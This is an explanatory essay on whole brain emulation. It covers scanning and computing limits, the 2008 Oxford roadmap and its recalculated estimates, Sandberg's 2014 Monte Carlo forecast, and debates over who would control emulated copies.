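# Brain Scanning and Computing Power as Limits on the Number and Control of Emulated Minds

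## What an emulation needs, and two ways of counting emulated minds

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular person's brain into software. A laboratory would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run it on suitable hardware, where it should behave much as the original brain would have. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Neuroscientists have built basic models that include every neuron of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, and each model reproduces a few of the animal's behaviours. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that a working copy of some small animal's brain function is perhaps several years away, and that human emulation might be achieved within the lifetime of people now alive.

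Emulation would require brain scans and computing power, both of which are expensive. The number of scans limits how many different people can be emulated, while computing power limits how many emulated minds can run at once.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) give the usual definition in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They define a simulation as something that reproduces the outward results of a system, and an emulation as something that also reproduces the internal causes of those results, down to some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if a friend asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory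 or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like, so an emulation has to start from the brain itself.

How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that details below some scale don't matter, much as a programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such scale. If brains do have one, engineers could emulate them without a theory of how thought arises, but would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

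### Scanning, translating and running

Sandberg and Bostrom split the job into three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

According to the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a human brain contains about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. A complete map of those connections is called a connectome, which Jain and Lichtman (2026) regard as the blueprint of brain function. Making one requires very sharp images, because the thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across and an ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres.

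Electron microscopy gets below that limit by using electrons instead of light, usually on slices of tissue a few tens of nanometres thick. It shows single synapses but little about which molecules are present. Harvard researchers used it to map one cubic millimetre of human brain and found 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. A technician embeds a piece of brain in a gel that swells in water, and the tissue grows with the gel, routinely by a factor of 4 to 16. Synapse-sized features then become large enough to see with a light microscope, and fluorescent labels can pick out particular proteins. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a whole human brain.

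Both methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, remove it from the skull and cut it up, a process that Zanichelli and colleagues call "inherently destructive". Scanners that work on living people are much too coarse, because even the most advanced functional MRI combines hundreds or thousands of neurons into one reading. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas's suggestion of putting tiny measuring devices inside a living brain, but they built their roadmap around slicing. With either method, the subject is dead by the time the imaging starts, and nobody can scan the same brain again from the beginning.

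Translation begins with software that lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one. People correct these mistakes by hand, a slow process that neuroscientists call proofreading. Of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the Harvard sample, Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 that people have fully proofread.

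Finding the other values a model needs is harder than completing the wiring diagram. These include the strength of each synapse and how quickly each neuron recovers after firing, among many others, and nobody yet knows how to get them from images. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a partial result, a 2021 experiment on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, but they still list the general problem as unsolved.

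Sceptics often point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which still has no working emulation although biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), answers that the worm is unusually hard to study, because it twists and swings its head too fast for microscopes to follow, and the best recordings capture about half its neurons, with the worm immobilised. On this view, modellers have failed because they lack data on the worm's neural activity, so the failure is weak evidence against the whole approach. A 2024 model of the fruit fly, which used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons, reproduced the fly's response to sugar reasonably well, but its builders had to silence most of the virtual brain.

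In small animals, researchers can narrow the gap by recording neurons at work and then scanning the same animal. This probably won't be possible for people, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect that we will never be able to record single neurons across the human brain. Researchers hope instead to learn from flies, fish and mice how a neuron's behaviour follows from its structure, and to apply that to a human scan. Until someone manages this, there will be no emulated people, however many microscopes and chips exist. Afterwards, much the same software should work for the next brain too, so translation affects whether there are emulated people more than how many there are.

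Running the model means updating its neurons and synapses, typically every tenth of a millisecond. Engineers measure the computing power needed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain span fifteen orders of magnitude, depending on the level of detail. The computer also needs memory for the state of every part. An emulated person would also need a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot body, because people who go without sensation or movement show mental deficits within a few days.

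In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest trial so far, simulating 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The program ran at 1/120 of the speed of a living brain. It was far from an emulation because the team extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

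### Templates and running copies

The scanned person is the template, and each emulation in operation is a running copy. A template can have any number of running copies, because the scan produces a file, and more copies can be started from the same file without another brain.

The number of templates cannot exceed the number of people whose brains a laboratory has scanned well enough. The number of running copies depends on the hardware:

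running copies = *C* / (*c* × *s*)

Here *C* is the total computing power in FLOP/s, *c* is the computing power one copy needs to keep pace with a living brain, and *s* is the speed at which the copies run, with 1 for real time and 2 for twice as fast. With 10 scans and enough hardware to run 1,000 copies in real time, there are 10 people and 1,000 copies, or 100 copies of each person if the operator divides the hardware evenly. The table changes one part of this example at a time.

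| Change | Scans | Hardware, in real-time copies | Speed | Different people | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Twice the scans | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Twice the hardware | 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Twice the speed | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 500 |
| A tenth of the speed | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |

With a fixed amount of computing power, an operator can run more copies only by running each one more slowly. The starting hardware delivers 1,000 hours of thinking per hour, whether it runs 10,000 copies at a tenth of real time or 500 copies at twice real time. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slowly if computing power is the bottleneck, which would limit how much the emulations could interact with the outside world. A copy running at a tenth of real time would experience an hour-long meeting as six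 minutes.

The formula gives an upper limit that real machines would fall short of. A slow copy takes up as much memory as a fast one, so 10,000 copies at a tenth of the speed need ten times the memory of the original thousand, unless the operator keeps most of them in storage and runs them in turns. Chips also lose time waiting for one another. The Fudan simulation would reach real time on about 1.7 million of the same processors if speed rose in proportion to their number, but Schons attributes its slowness mainly to communication between chips, which would increase with more chips.

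If hardware is very scarce, the number of copies it can run also limits how many different people can run at once. With 10 scans and machines for only four copies, at most four different people can run at any moment, and the rest are stored as files until their turn.

Copies of one template start out the same and drift apart as their experiences differ, so a thousand copies made from ten people would be a much less varied population than a thousand people. Counting templates makes sense only if each emulation resembles a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour, from an individual one, which is closer to its original than to any other brain. If all emulations were generic, thousands of copies could be running without any templates. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, since researchers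 will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains.

### A cost paid once and a cost paid every hour

A laboratory scans each person once, but every copy uses hardware for as long as it runs. Suppose, for illustration, that one scan costs as much as the hardware to run one copy for 10,000 years. If the holder of the scan file runs 100 copies for a century, the scan doubles the cost of each copy-year. With 10,000 copies, it adds one per cent. The hardware cost per copy-year does not fall in this way, because every extra copy needs its own share of the machines.

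Each new person, on the other hand, requires another scan. Schons scales up from the mouse by a factor of a thousand and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion dollars and each later one tens of billions. The difference is mainly the cost of buying the microscopes. His figures assume current equipment prices and software that does nearly all the proofreading. They are rough, but their order of magnitude suggests that for anyone who already has a good file, making another copy would usually cost far less than scanning another person. The economist Robin Hanson has built a scenario on similar reasoning, in which the economy is made up of many copies of a few hundred people.

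The timing of the two costs also matters for control. If a government closed every scanning laboratory, no new people could be scanned, but the existing copies would keep running until it cut off their hardware.

### Who could hold the scarce input

Four parties could have something to sell or withhold. One is the person to be scanned, whose brain is unique but who can bargain only before the scan. Afterwards the person is dead, and any share in the proceeds depends on the contract they left or on any legal rights of their heirs or the copies.

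Zanichelli and colleagues note that only a handful of facilities in the world have several of the fast electron microscopes needed to scan large volumes, so a few owners could have a good deal of control over who gets scanned. But each person needs to be scanned only once, so the owners have no control over later copies unless they keep the scan file.

A scan file is the data needed to start an emulation, as distinct from the raw images. Its holder is in a stronger position, because they can start copies wherever there are machines to run them, and a rival cannot make a new file from the same person since the brain is gone. But files are easy to duplicate, so a single leak creates a second holder.

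The hardware's owner can charge by the hour, choose whose copies run and at what speed, and switch them off. But copies can usually run just as well in another data centre, so owners have real power only when computing is scarce everywhere or a few of them own most of it.

One company might fill several of these roles, and Sandberg and Bostrom think a firm is unlikely to pursue emulation without solid prospects of owning what it develops. They also link the type of control to the type of shortage. If the last obstacle is scanner throughput or computing power, enough money will clear it, so the governments or companies that control the money largely decide when emulation arrives. Spending does much less to close gaps in neuroscience.

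## The 2008 Oxford roadmap: scanning and running one human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed how emulation might be done. In an earlier technical study, in 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had predicted that a complete analysis of the connections in a human brain was only a few decades away. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the price of the necessary computing power and when it would be available, and how many machines and years the scanning would take. They called the document a first draft, and most of its figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

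### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, a workshop participant, proposed a scale for how finely a model divides up the brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted into eleven levels. Level 1 models the mind as a set of high-level modules that process information, as in early artificial intelligence. Level 11 models quantum interactions within and between molecules. Higher-numbered levels require less theory, because scientists understand basic mechanics better than they understand what brain regions compute, but they require more data and far more computing power.

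Most of the discussion concerned levels 4 to 6. At level 4, the spiking neural network, each neuron is a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. The model also tracks the changing state of every connection. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and calculates the currents, voltages and ion concentrations in each one. Level 6, the metabolome, uses ten times as many compartments and also calculates the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each.

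In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suspected that the first emulations would need parts of levels 8 and 9, which model protein complexes, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers knew what to leave out. If those two were right, the first emulation would need far more hardware than later ones.

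The choice of level also affects whether the result is a particular person. Fiala thought level 4 was probably the lowest that could capture what is specific to one brain, while other participants put the minimum at level 5. A laboratory that used a coarser model might produce only a generic emulation.

The scanner's task also depends on the level of emulation. For levels 4 to 6, the workshop agreed on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged that electron microscopy was already sharp enough for levels 4 and 5. From level 6 onward, sharper images would help little, because the scanner would have to identify proteins, metabolites or RNA.

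### The computing estimate

Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied three numbers for each level:

FLOP/s = things to update × operations per update × updates per second

They estimated memory separately, by counting the bytes that the model has to store.

| Level | Things to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s, as published | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
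| 5, electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| 6, metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes |

The full range is much wider. Averaging over groups of neurons, at level 3, takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while tracking the location of protein complexes, at level 9, takes 10³⁰. Following every molecule would take 10⁴³.

Multiplying the numbers in the level 4 row gives 10¹⁹, ten times the published figure. The error matters little, because replacing the row's 10¹⁵ synapses with the more recent count of 170 trillion gives 1.7 × 10¹⁸, less than twice the published figure.

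The estimate for level 5 is less certain. The total of 10²² operations per second is correct if the model uses a thousand operations per compartment for each time step of a tenth of a millisecond. But the label in the roadmap's table gives a thousand operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹. An appendix uses 1,200 operations per second for each of the 10¹⁵ compartments, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸, about 8,000 times less than the main table. Depending on one conversion of units, the same neuron model therefore needs either about as much computing power as level 4 or ten thousand times more. The figure of 10²² is best read as the top of a range.

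Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when one million dollars would buy enough hardware to meet these demands. They assumed memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years. They used two trends for processing, a cautious one from ordinary computers (tenfold every 6.4 years) and an optimistic one from supercomputers (tenfold every 3.7 years).

| Level | Enough memory | Processing, ordinary computers | Processing, supercomputers, as published | Processing, supercomputers, recalculated for $1 million |
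|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6, metabolome | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The last column corrects an apparent mistake in the published supercomputer dates. They seem to start from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost around $100 million, a hundred times the stated budget. Sandberg and Bostrom's own price-performance formula gives dates about seven years later. The error is clearest in their advice to subtract 11.1 years for a billion-dollar "Manhattan project". That would put a level 4 computer in 2008, when the world's fastest machine had about a thousandth of the necessary speed.

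The roadmap's main conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough. This still holds with the corrected date of 2041, but it depends on the optimistic trend. On the cautious trend, a buyer with a million dollars would have to wait until 2068, and a buyer with a billion until about 2049.

### The scanning estimate

A voxel is the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. At 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres each, a human brain comes to about 1.1 × 10²¹ of them, which corresponds to 1.4 litres of tissue, a reasonable size for a brain. (Elsewhere the roadmap has 1.4 × 10²¹, which would need a brain of about 1.75 litres.)

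Sandberg and Bostrom based their slicing estimate on a Harvard prototype called ATLUM. It turns a block of tissue on a steel axle against a diamond knife, shaves off one very thin section per turn and collects the sections on a long tape. At its 2008 speed it would have needed about three months to slice 10 cubic millimetres. A human brain has almost 140,000 times that volume, so one machine would need some 34,000 years. A thousand machines, each ten times faster than the prototype, would finish in 3.4 years, close to the published figure of 3.5.

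The imaging takes longer still. A scanning electron microscope with one beam recorded about a million voxels per second from such sections, and at that rate a whole brain would take 35 million years. Sandberg and Bostrom shortened this in steps:

- Imaging only a tenth of the tissue at full resolution leaves 3.5 million years.
- Giving the microscope 1,000 beams leaves 3,500 years.
- Using 1,000 such microscopes leaves 3.5 years, which matches their "less than 4 years".

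The work therefore takes about 3,500 scope-years, where one scope-year is the output of one microscope running continuously for a year. If imaging started only after the last slice was cut, one brain would occupy the machines for about seven years. Imaging the first tapes while cutting continued would bring the total closer to four.

The tape preserves every section, so an operator can make a quick, coarse pass and then return to only part of the tissue for full resolution. The insides of cell bodies and the long fibers of white matter can be imaged at lower resolution. Rival machines of the time imaged the surface of a block and then destroyed that surface to reach the next layer, so they could image each voxel only once. But the one-tenth share of tissue needing full resolution is an assumption. If the share were half, the same microscopes would take 17 years.

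Much of this equipment did not exist. ATLUM did, but the largest piece it had sliced was about 0.1 cubic millimetres, less than a ten-millionth of the volume of a human brain, and nobody had built a version that ran ten times faster. Nobody had built a 1,000-beam microscope either. Sandberg and Bostrom thought one could arrive within ten years, because chip manufacturers were developing machines that draw circuits with many electron beams, and engineers could probably adapt these for imaging.

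The estimate also leaves out two difficult jobs, cutting the brain into blocks and tracing its neurons. ATLUM took samples only a millimetre or two wide, so technicians would have to cut the brain into many blocks, and each cut damages tissue. A long nerve fibre crosses many of these seams, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought the seams might be the main source of lost data. In 2008 a person needed one to two hours to trace the membranes in a single cubic micrometre, which for a human brain means more than a hundred billion years of labour. The scanning plan is useful only if software does almost all of the tracing.

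### Who would pay for better machines

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to keep improving regardless of demand for emulation, because a mass market paid for them. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depended on research grants and a few specialised customers, so their funding was smaller and less steady. Some tasks had hardly any use outside emulation, including handling huge numbers of tissue blocks, scanning at very high volume, and identifying cell types and synapses automatically. Sandberg and Bostrom considered these the most in need of support and the hardest to forecast. The many-beam microscope was a partial exception, since the chip industry was paying for much of its development.

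They were right that computing would find other customers. The biggest is now artificial intelligence. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the research company Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. But the boom has not helped every kind of computer. Only 27 of the 500 fastest supercomputers on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest on record, and ITPro reports that large cloud companies' purchases have made memory and other components hard to get. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned of a similar problem, that the mass market might move in a direction poorly suited to emulation.

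### Forecasts that have come due

The level 4 estimate is one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. TOP500 (2026), the project that ranks the world's supercomputers, counted five machines above that speed in June 2026. The fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, reaches 2.2 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). If top speeds had grown tenfold every 3.7 years from Roadrunner's, the fastest machine would now reach about 100 exaflops. The forecast for smaller machines was further off. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula for the 500th machine on the list gives about 0.6 exaflops for late 2026, while the actual machine runs at 0.003 exaflops.

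Since 2008 the speed of the fastest computer has grown tenfold about every 5.4 years. If that continued, it would reach the 10²² FLOP/s of level 5 in about 2046, and a million-dollar computer would get there much later. Electricity is another obstacle. The most efficient exaflop machine, Jupiter in Germany, draws 15.8 megawatts. At the same efficiency, one copy at level 4 would draw about 16 megawatts, and one at level 5 about 158 gigawatts, the output of more than a hundred large power stations.

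Computing prices have fallen much more slowly than the optimistic trend implied. Under the corrected roadmap figure, a million dollars would buy an exaflop in 2026. Lux, a new American government supercomputer, runs at about a third of that speed and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). However the $1 billion is split between them, the forecast price was probably too low by a factor of hundreds.

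These speeds are for calculations with 64-bit numbers. AI chips are much faster with shorter numbers, and Lux reaches 20 exaflops with 8-bit ones. Nobody knows whether an emulation could work at that precision. If it could, Lux would have twenty times the processing speed that level 4 needs, but its graphics chips hold only 1.1 petabytes of memory, a seventh of the requirement. Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to become affordable well before processing, though they noted that memory access time was improving only tenfold every 19 years. Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

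The 1,000-beam microscope was due by about 2018. Sandberg and Bostrom's machine would have scanned a billion voxels per second, and that rate is a better benchmark than the number of beams, because fewer but faster beams would do just as well. Electron microscopes have become faster since 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues credit that speed, together with better software, for the complete maps of adult fruit fly brains and the imaging of several larval zebrafish brains. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

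### Why the order of arrival matters

Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that scanning, translation and computing would all be ready at the same time, and they thought the consequences would depend on which came last.

If computing power were the last requirement to be met, there would be some warning before the first human emulation. Laboratories would already have the scans and the software, so they would emulate small brains first and larger ones as computers became cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the computing a brain needs is proportional to its number of synapses, and calculated how many years before a human brain each animal's brain would become affordable to emulate.

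| Animal | Share of human synapses | Years before a human, supercomputer trend | Years before a human, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.1% | 11 | 19 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 9.6 | 16 |
| Cat | 3% | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Macaque | 14% | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Slower progress in computing means a longer warning. If the fastest machines keep improving at the rate they have since 2008, the gap between emulating a mouse brain and a human one would be about 16 years. A project that suddenly spent a thousand times more on hardware could make the warning much shorter.

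If scan resolution, scan interpretation or the simulation of neurons were the last obstacle, emulation could come as a surprise. Plenty of computing power would already be available, so a small project with modest computers could move quickly from simple animals to people. Society would have little time to prepare.

The roadmap's scanning estimate makes that surprise harder to believe. A small project could move so fast only if somebody already owned enough machines to scan a human brain. High-volume scanning has little use outside emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that slow progress in one field reduces the demand and funding for others. Few funders would pay for thousands of machines before anyone knew how to use the scans. After a breakthrough, the successful group would probably have to build the machines and then spend several years scanning one brain, and other people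 would notice. Cutting and storing the slices earlier would save some time, but scanning them would still take 3,500 microscope-years.

Scanning can therefore delay emulation in two ways. Microscopes may be unable to resolve the necessary detail, which is a research problem that extra money may not solve quickly. There may also be too few microscopes, which money can fix, as it can a shortage of computing power. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to come under "political or economical control to a greater degree" if either shortage were the last obstacle.

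The scale of the equipment supports this. Few organisations could buy 1,000 slicing machines and 1,000 advanced microscopes, or power a computer that draws 158 gigawatts. A government could also see such a project coming and block it or fund it. But Sandberg and Bostrom were writing about control over when the first emulation arrives. The workshop had deliberately set aside social and economic questions, and their argument does not show who would control the copies afterwards.

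In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power for real-time emulation and money for large scanning facilities. They gave no probabilities, but in 2014 Sandberg assigned some to the possible orders in which the technologies could arrive. Later evidence gives more weight to a third obstacle, translating scan data into a working model, which is still unsolved. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

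## Sandberg's 2014 simulation of which technology would arrive last

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely computing, scanning and neuroscience each were to be the last to become good enough for brain emulation. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times, and each run was a possible future in which the three became good enough on different dates.

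### One run of the model

Sandberg kept the roadmap's three requirements of scanning, translating and running, and added a fourth, a project with enough money to buy the computer. Each run of the simulation has six steps.

1. Choose a level of detail at random, centred around level 5 of the roadmap's scale (the electrical behaviour of neurons) and usually within about one level of it. This sets the computing power that one emulation needs.
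2. Choose a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Every tenfold range is equally likely, so the middle budget is about $30 million.
3. Choose a curve for the future price of computing.
4. Find the year when the budget first buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time.
5. Choose a year within the next 30 in which serious research on scanning begins, and then choose how long scanning and neuroscience each take from that year.
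6. Compare the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives on the latest of them.

The level of detail matters as much as the budget. In the roadmap's estimates, level 6 requires a thousand times as much computing power as level 5, and the largest budget is also a thousand times the smallest.

Sandberg projected the price of computing from historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. In each run, the program fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of the data points, so that progress is fast at first and eventually levels off. Sandberg chose this shape because physics limits how much any computer can do. In 2100 the median curve gives 7.7 × 10²⁰ million instructions per second for each dollar, and 90% of the curves fall between 1.3 × 10⁹ and 3.0 × 10⁴⁶. If one instruction counts as one of the roadmap's operations, a billion dollars at the low end would buy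 enough computing power for level 5 but not level 6, and a million dollars would not buy enough for level 5. At the high end, a single dollar would buy about 300 times the computing power that a kilogram of matter can provide, according to Sandberg's own source on physical limits.

Sandberg treated scanning as an engineering project, comparable to the mapping of the human genome. The program draws the project's duration from a distribution with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, then makes any negative result positive, which raises the average to nearly 12 years. Since research starts about 15 years into the simulation on average, the first scanner is ready around 2041 in a typical run.

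Sandberg gives the arrival time of the necessary neuroscience a standard deviation of 30 years, because success depends on funding, skill and luck. He admits that nobody can say how long such a problem will take until they know what kind of problem it is, and by then the forecast is no longer useful. He also assumes that a solution exists.

### Dates and shares

Sandberg repeated the simulation with older computing data, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and with a curve that never levels off.

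| | 2006 data, levelling off | 2001 data, levelling off | No levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of successful runs by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Runs that never succeed | 20% | 51% | none |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | nearly always |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | rarely |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | rarely |

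In the main version of the simulation, only 2.4% of successful runs produce an emulation before 2040. A run fails if the price of computing levels off before the project can afford an emulation. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% failure rate as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible. But he concludes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than 10²⁷ million instructions per second, roughly what a model of the brain's proteins would need.

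When failed runs are included, hardware is the main obstacle in both datasets. It either stops the run or comes last in about 65% of all runs with the newer data and 67% with the 2001 data. Neuroscience accounts for roughly a quarter of all runs in both versions, and scanning for 6% and 8%. The table puts hardware ahead in one dataset and neuroscience in the other, but its shares must refer to successful runs only, because with the 2001 data hardware stops 51% of all runs and yet comes last in just 32%.

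Hanson objected to the levelling-off curve in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to an earlier version of the model that used the 2001 data. He accepted that progress in computing could slow, but found it "crazy implausible" that costs would soon stop falling for good, leaving brains grown in wombs cheaper than computed ones. He also pointed out that a fixed range of budgets implies that the economy stops growing.

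In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, one commenter replied that growing a brain could easily remain cheaper than simulating it protein by protein, but that a computer might still do the same job in a simpler way. Another commenter tried curves whose slope could change in future, and found that past data were not enough to tell which way the curves would bend.

Removing the ceiling from the computing curve delays the median date for emulation by 51 years, because the curve without a ceiling follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. This delay is longer than the 27 years between the earliest and latest quarters of results in the main version, so the choice of computing curve affects the forecast more than the random variation within that version.

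### Overshoot

The order of arrival also affects how many copies could run at the start. Sandberg measures this with overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware could run when the first emulation becomes possible:

overshoot = $1 million / cost of the hardware for one real-time copy

Sandberg chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price would start to compete with human workers. As an illustration, suppose a project has $100 million, which first buys enough hardware for one copy in 2045, and computing prices then fall tenfold every five years.

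| Scan and model ready by | Hardware for one copy | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | $100 million | 0.01 |
| 2050 | $10 million | 0.1 |
| 2060 | $100,000 | 10 |
| 2070 | $1,000 | 1,000 |

If hardware arrives last, the project can afford only one copy, and overshoot lies between 0.001 and 1, depending on the budget. Each year that scanning or neuroscience lags behind hardware makes the first copies cheaper. The spare hardware could also run copies faster, to the extent that a brain's computation can be split between chips.

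In the most tightly clustered half of Sandberg's runs, overshoot is below 1,000. In the top quarter it is at least several billion, and in the top tenth at least 10¹⁶, enough for one million dollars of hardware to run more than a million emulations for every living person. These cases combine a brain that turns out to be simple, a late breakthrough and a very steep computing curve. Sandberg doubts how plausible they are, and some of their computing curves exceed the physical limits he quotes, so the moderate values are more useful.

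Sandberg says in one sentence that scan-limited scenarios may lead to "few brains" serving as templates for many emulations. In the example above, if scanning came last in 2070 and a laboratory had scanned one person, a billion dollars of hardware could run a million copies of that person.

### Why the 8% says little about templates

Sandberg asks readers to take his predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. This is especially true of the share of runs in which scanning came last. In the runs where hardware was ready in time, neuroscience came last about four times as often as scanning, or three times as often with the older data, mainly because he gave neuroscience three times the spread of scanning.

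He also left the cost of scanning out of the model, so a scanner arrives after some number of years regardless of its price or how many microscopes it takes. Schons's later estimate of the cost of the first human connectome is a hundred times the largest hardware budget in the simulation. If each project had to pay for its scan as well as its computer, scanning would come last much more often.

The larger problem is that the model stops at the first scan. Suppose a laboratory uses the roadmap's thousand microscopes for three and a half years and finishes scanning one brain in 2045, but computers are not cheap enough for emulation until 2060. Sandberg's program records this run as limited by hardware. If the laboratory keeps its machines busy, it can scan four more people by 2060, which gives it five templates to emulate. Each further one takes another three and a half years. There would therefore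 be few templates in any of the runs, including the 92% in which scanning did not come last.

A comment on Overcoming Bias, apparently by Hanson, takes the opposite view. Its writer expects that scanning will destroy the brain at first, but that laboratories will still make enough scans "to fill an em economy" ("em" is Hanson's word for an emulation). The comment gives no cost or number of scans, so it does not settle the question.

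### Budgets above a billion dollars

Single computing projects now cost far more than the model's limit of $1 billion. In Sandberg's calculation, multiplying the budget by a hundred has the same effect as waiting for prices to fall a hundredfold. Depending on which of the roadmap's two price trends is used, a $100 billion project could run its first emulation about 7 or 13 years before a $1 billion project, and about 13 or 22 years before one with the middle budget of $30 million. With budgets that large, more of the simulation's runs would succeed, and hardware would less often be the last technology to arrive.

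A project might rent its computers instead of buying them. In a 2008 guest post that appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), James Miller calculated that a group with $300 million that needed only a thousand hours of computing could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. Miller also expected the first emulation to run slowly, perhaps ten times slower than a person. Sandberg left slow emulations out of his model, though he noted that they could arrive earlier.

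Other changes push the date back, including the slow fall in computing prices since 2008 and the memory limits that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. The model leaves out memory and the cost of energy. Sandberg calculated that most first emulations would use much more power than a living brain, and some would use more than the world's electricity production at the time. A richer project would have a worse energy problem because it would start earlier, with less efficient chips.

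*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists scanning and "functionalization", which means turning the scan into a working model, as the requirements for emulation, and does not list computing. This fits a world where money for hardware is plentiful, but there overshoot per million dollars understates how many copies the richest owners could run. If a copy cost $100,000 when neuroscience caught up, overshoot would be only 10, but a company with $100 billion of suitable machines could run a million copies almost at once.

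### How long the first group would stay ahead

Hanson and Carl Shulman, another guest author in the 2008 debate, argued about what a group in that position could do. Hanson thought the transition could go fairly smoothly if scanning and cell modelling were good enough well before computers were cheap enough. Emulated workers would then replace human workers gradually as costs fell. But he accepted that if one group made the last modelling breakthrough when an emulation would already cost far less than a human worker, the group could become enormously wealthy.

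Sandberg still found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He thought dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He also thought that there are probably few workable approaches to emulation, that news of a success would attract investment, and that information would leak.

Shulman replied that a year could be enough for a group with plenty of hardware, because it could put its emulations to work on improving emulation software. He described the process with three quantities: *s* is the research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

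d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

and *e* itself rises as *s* grows. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, both double at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval ten times shorter. A doubling that took a year would take about five weeks. If improvements become hard to find, *e* rises more slowly and growth can fade, especially with little hardware. Hanson expected exactly this pattern, with several easy tenfold gains in efficiency followed by much harder ones.

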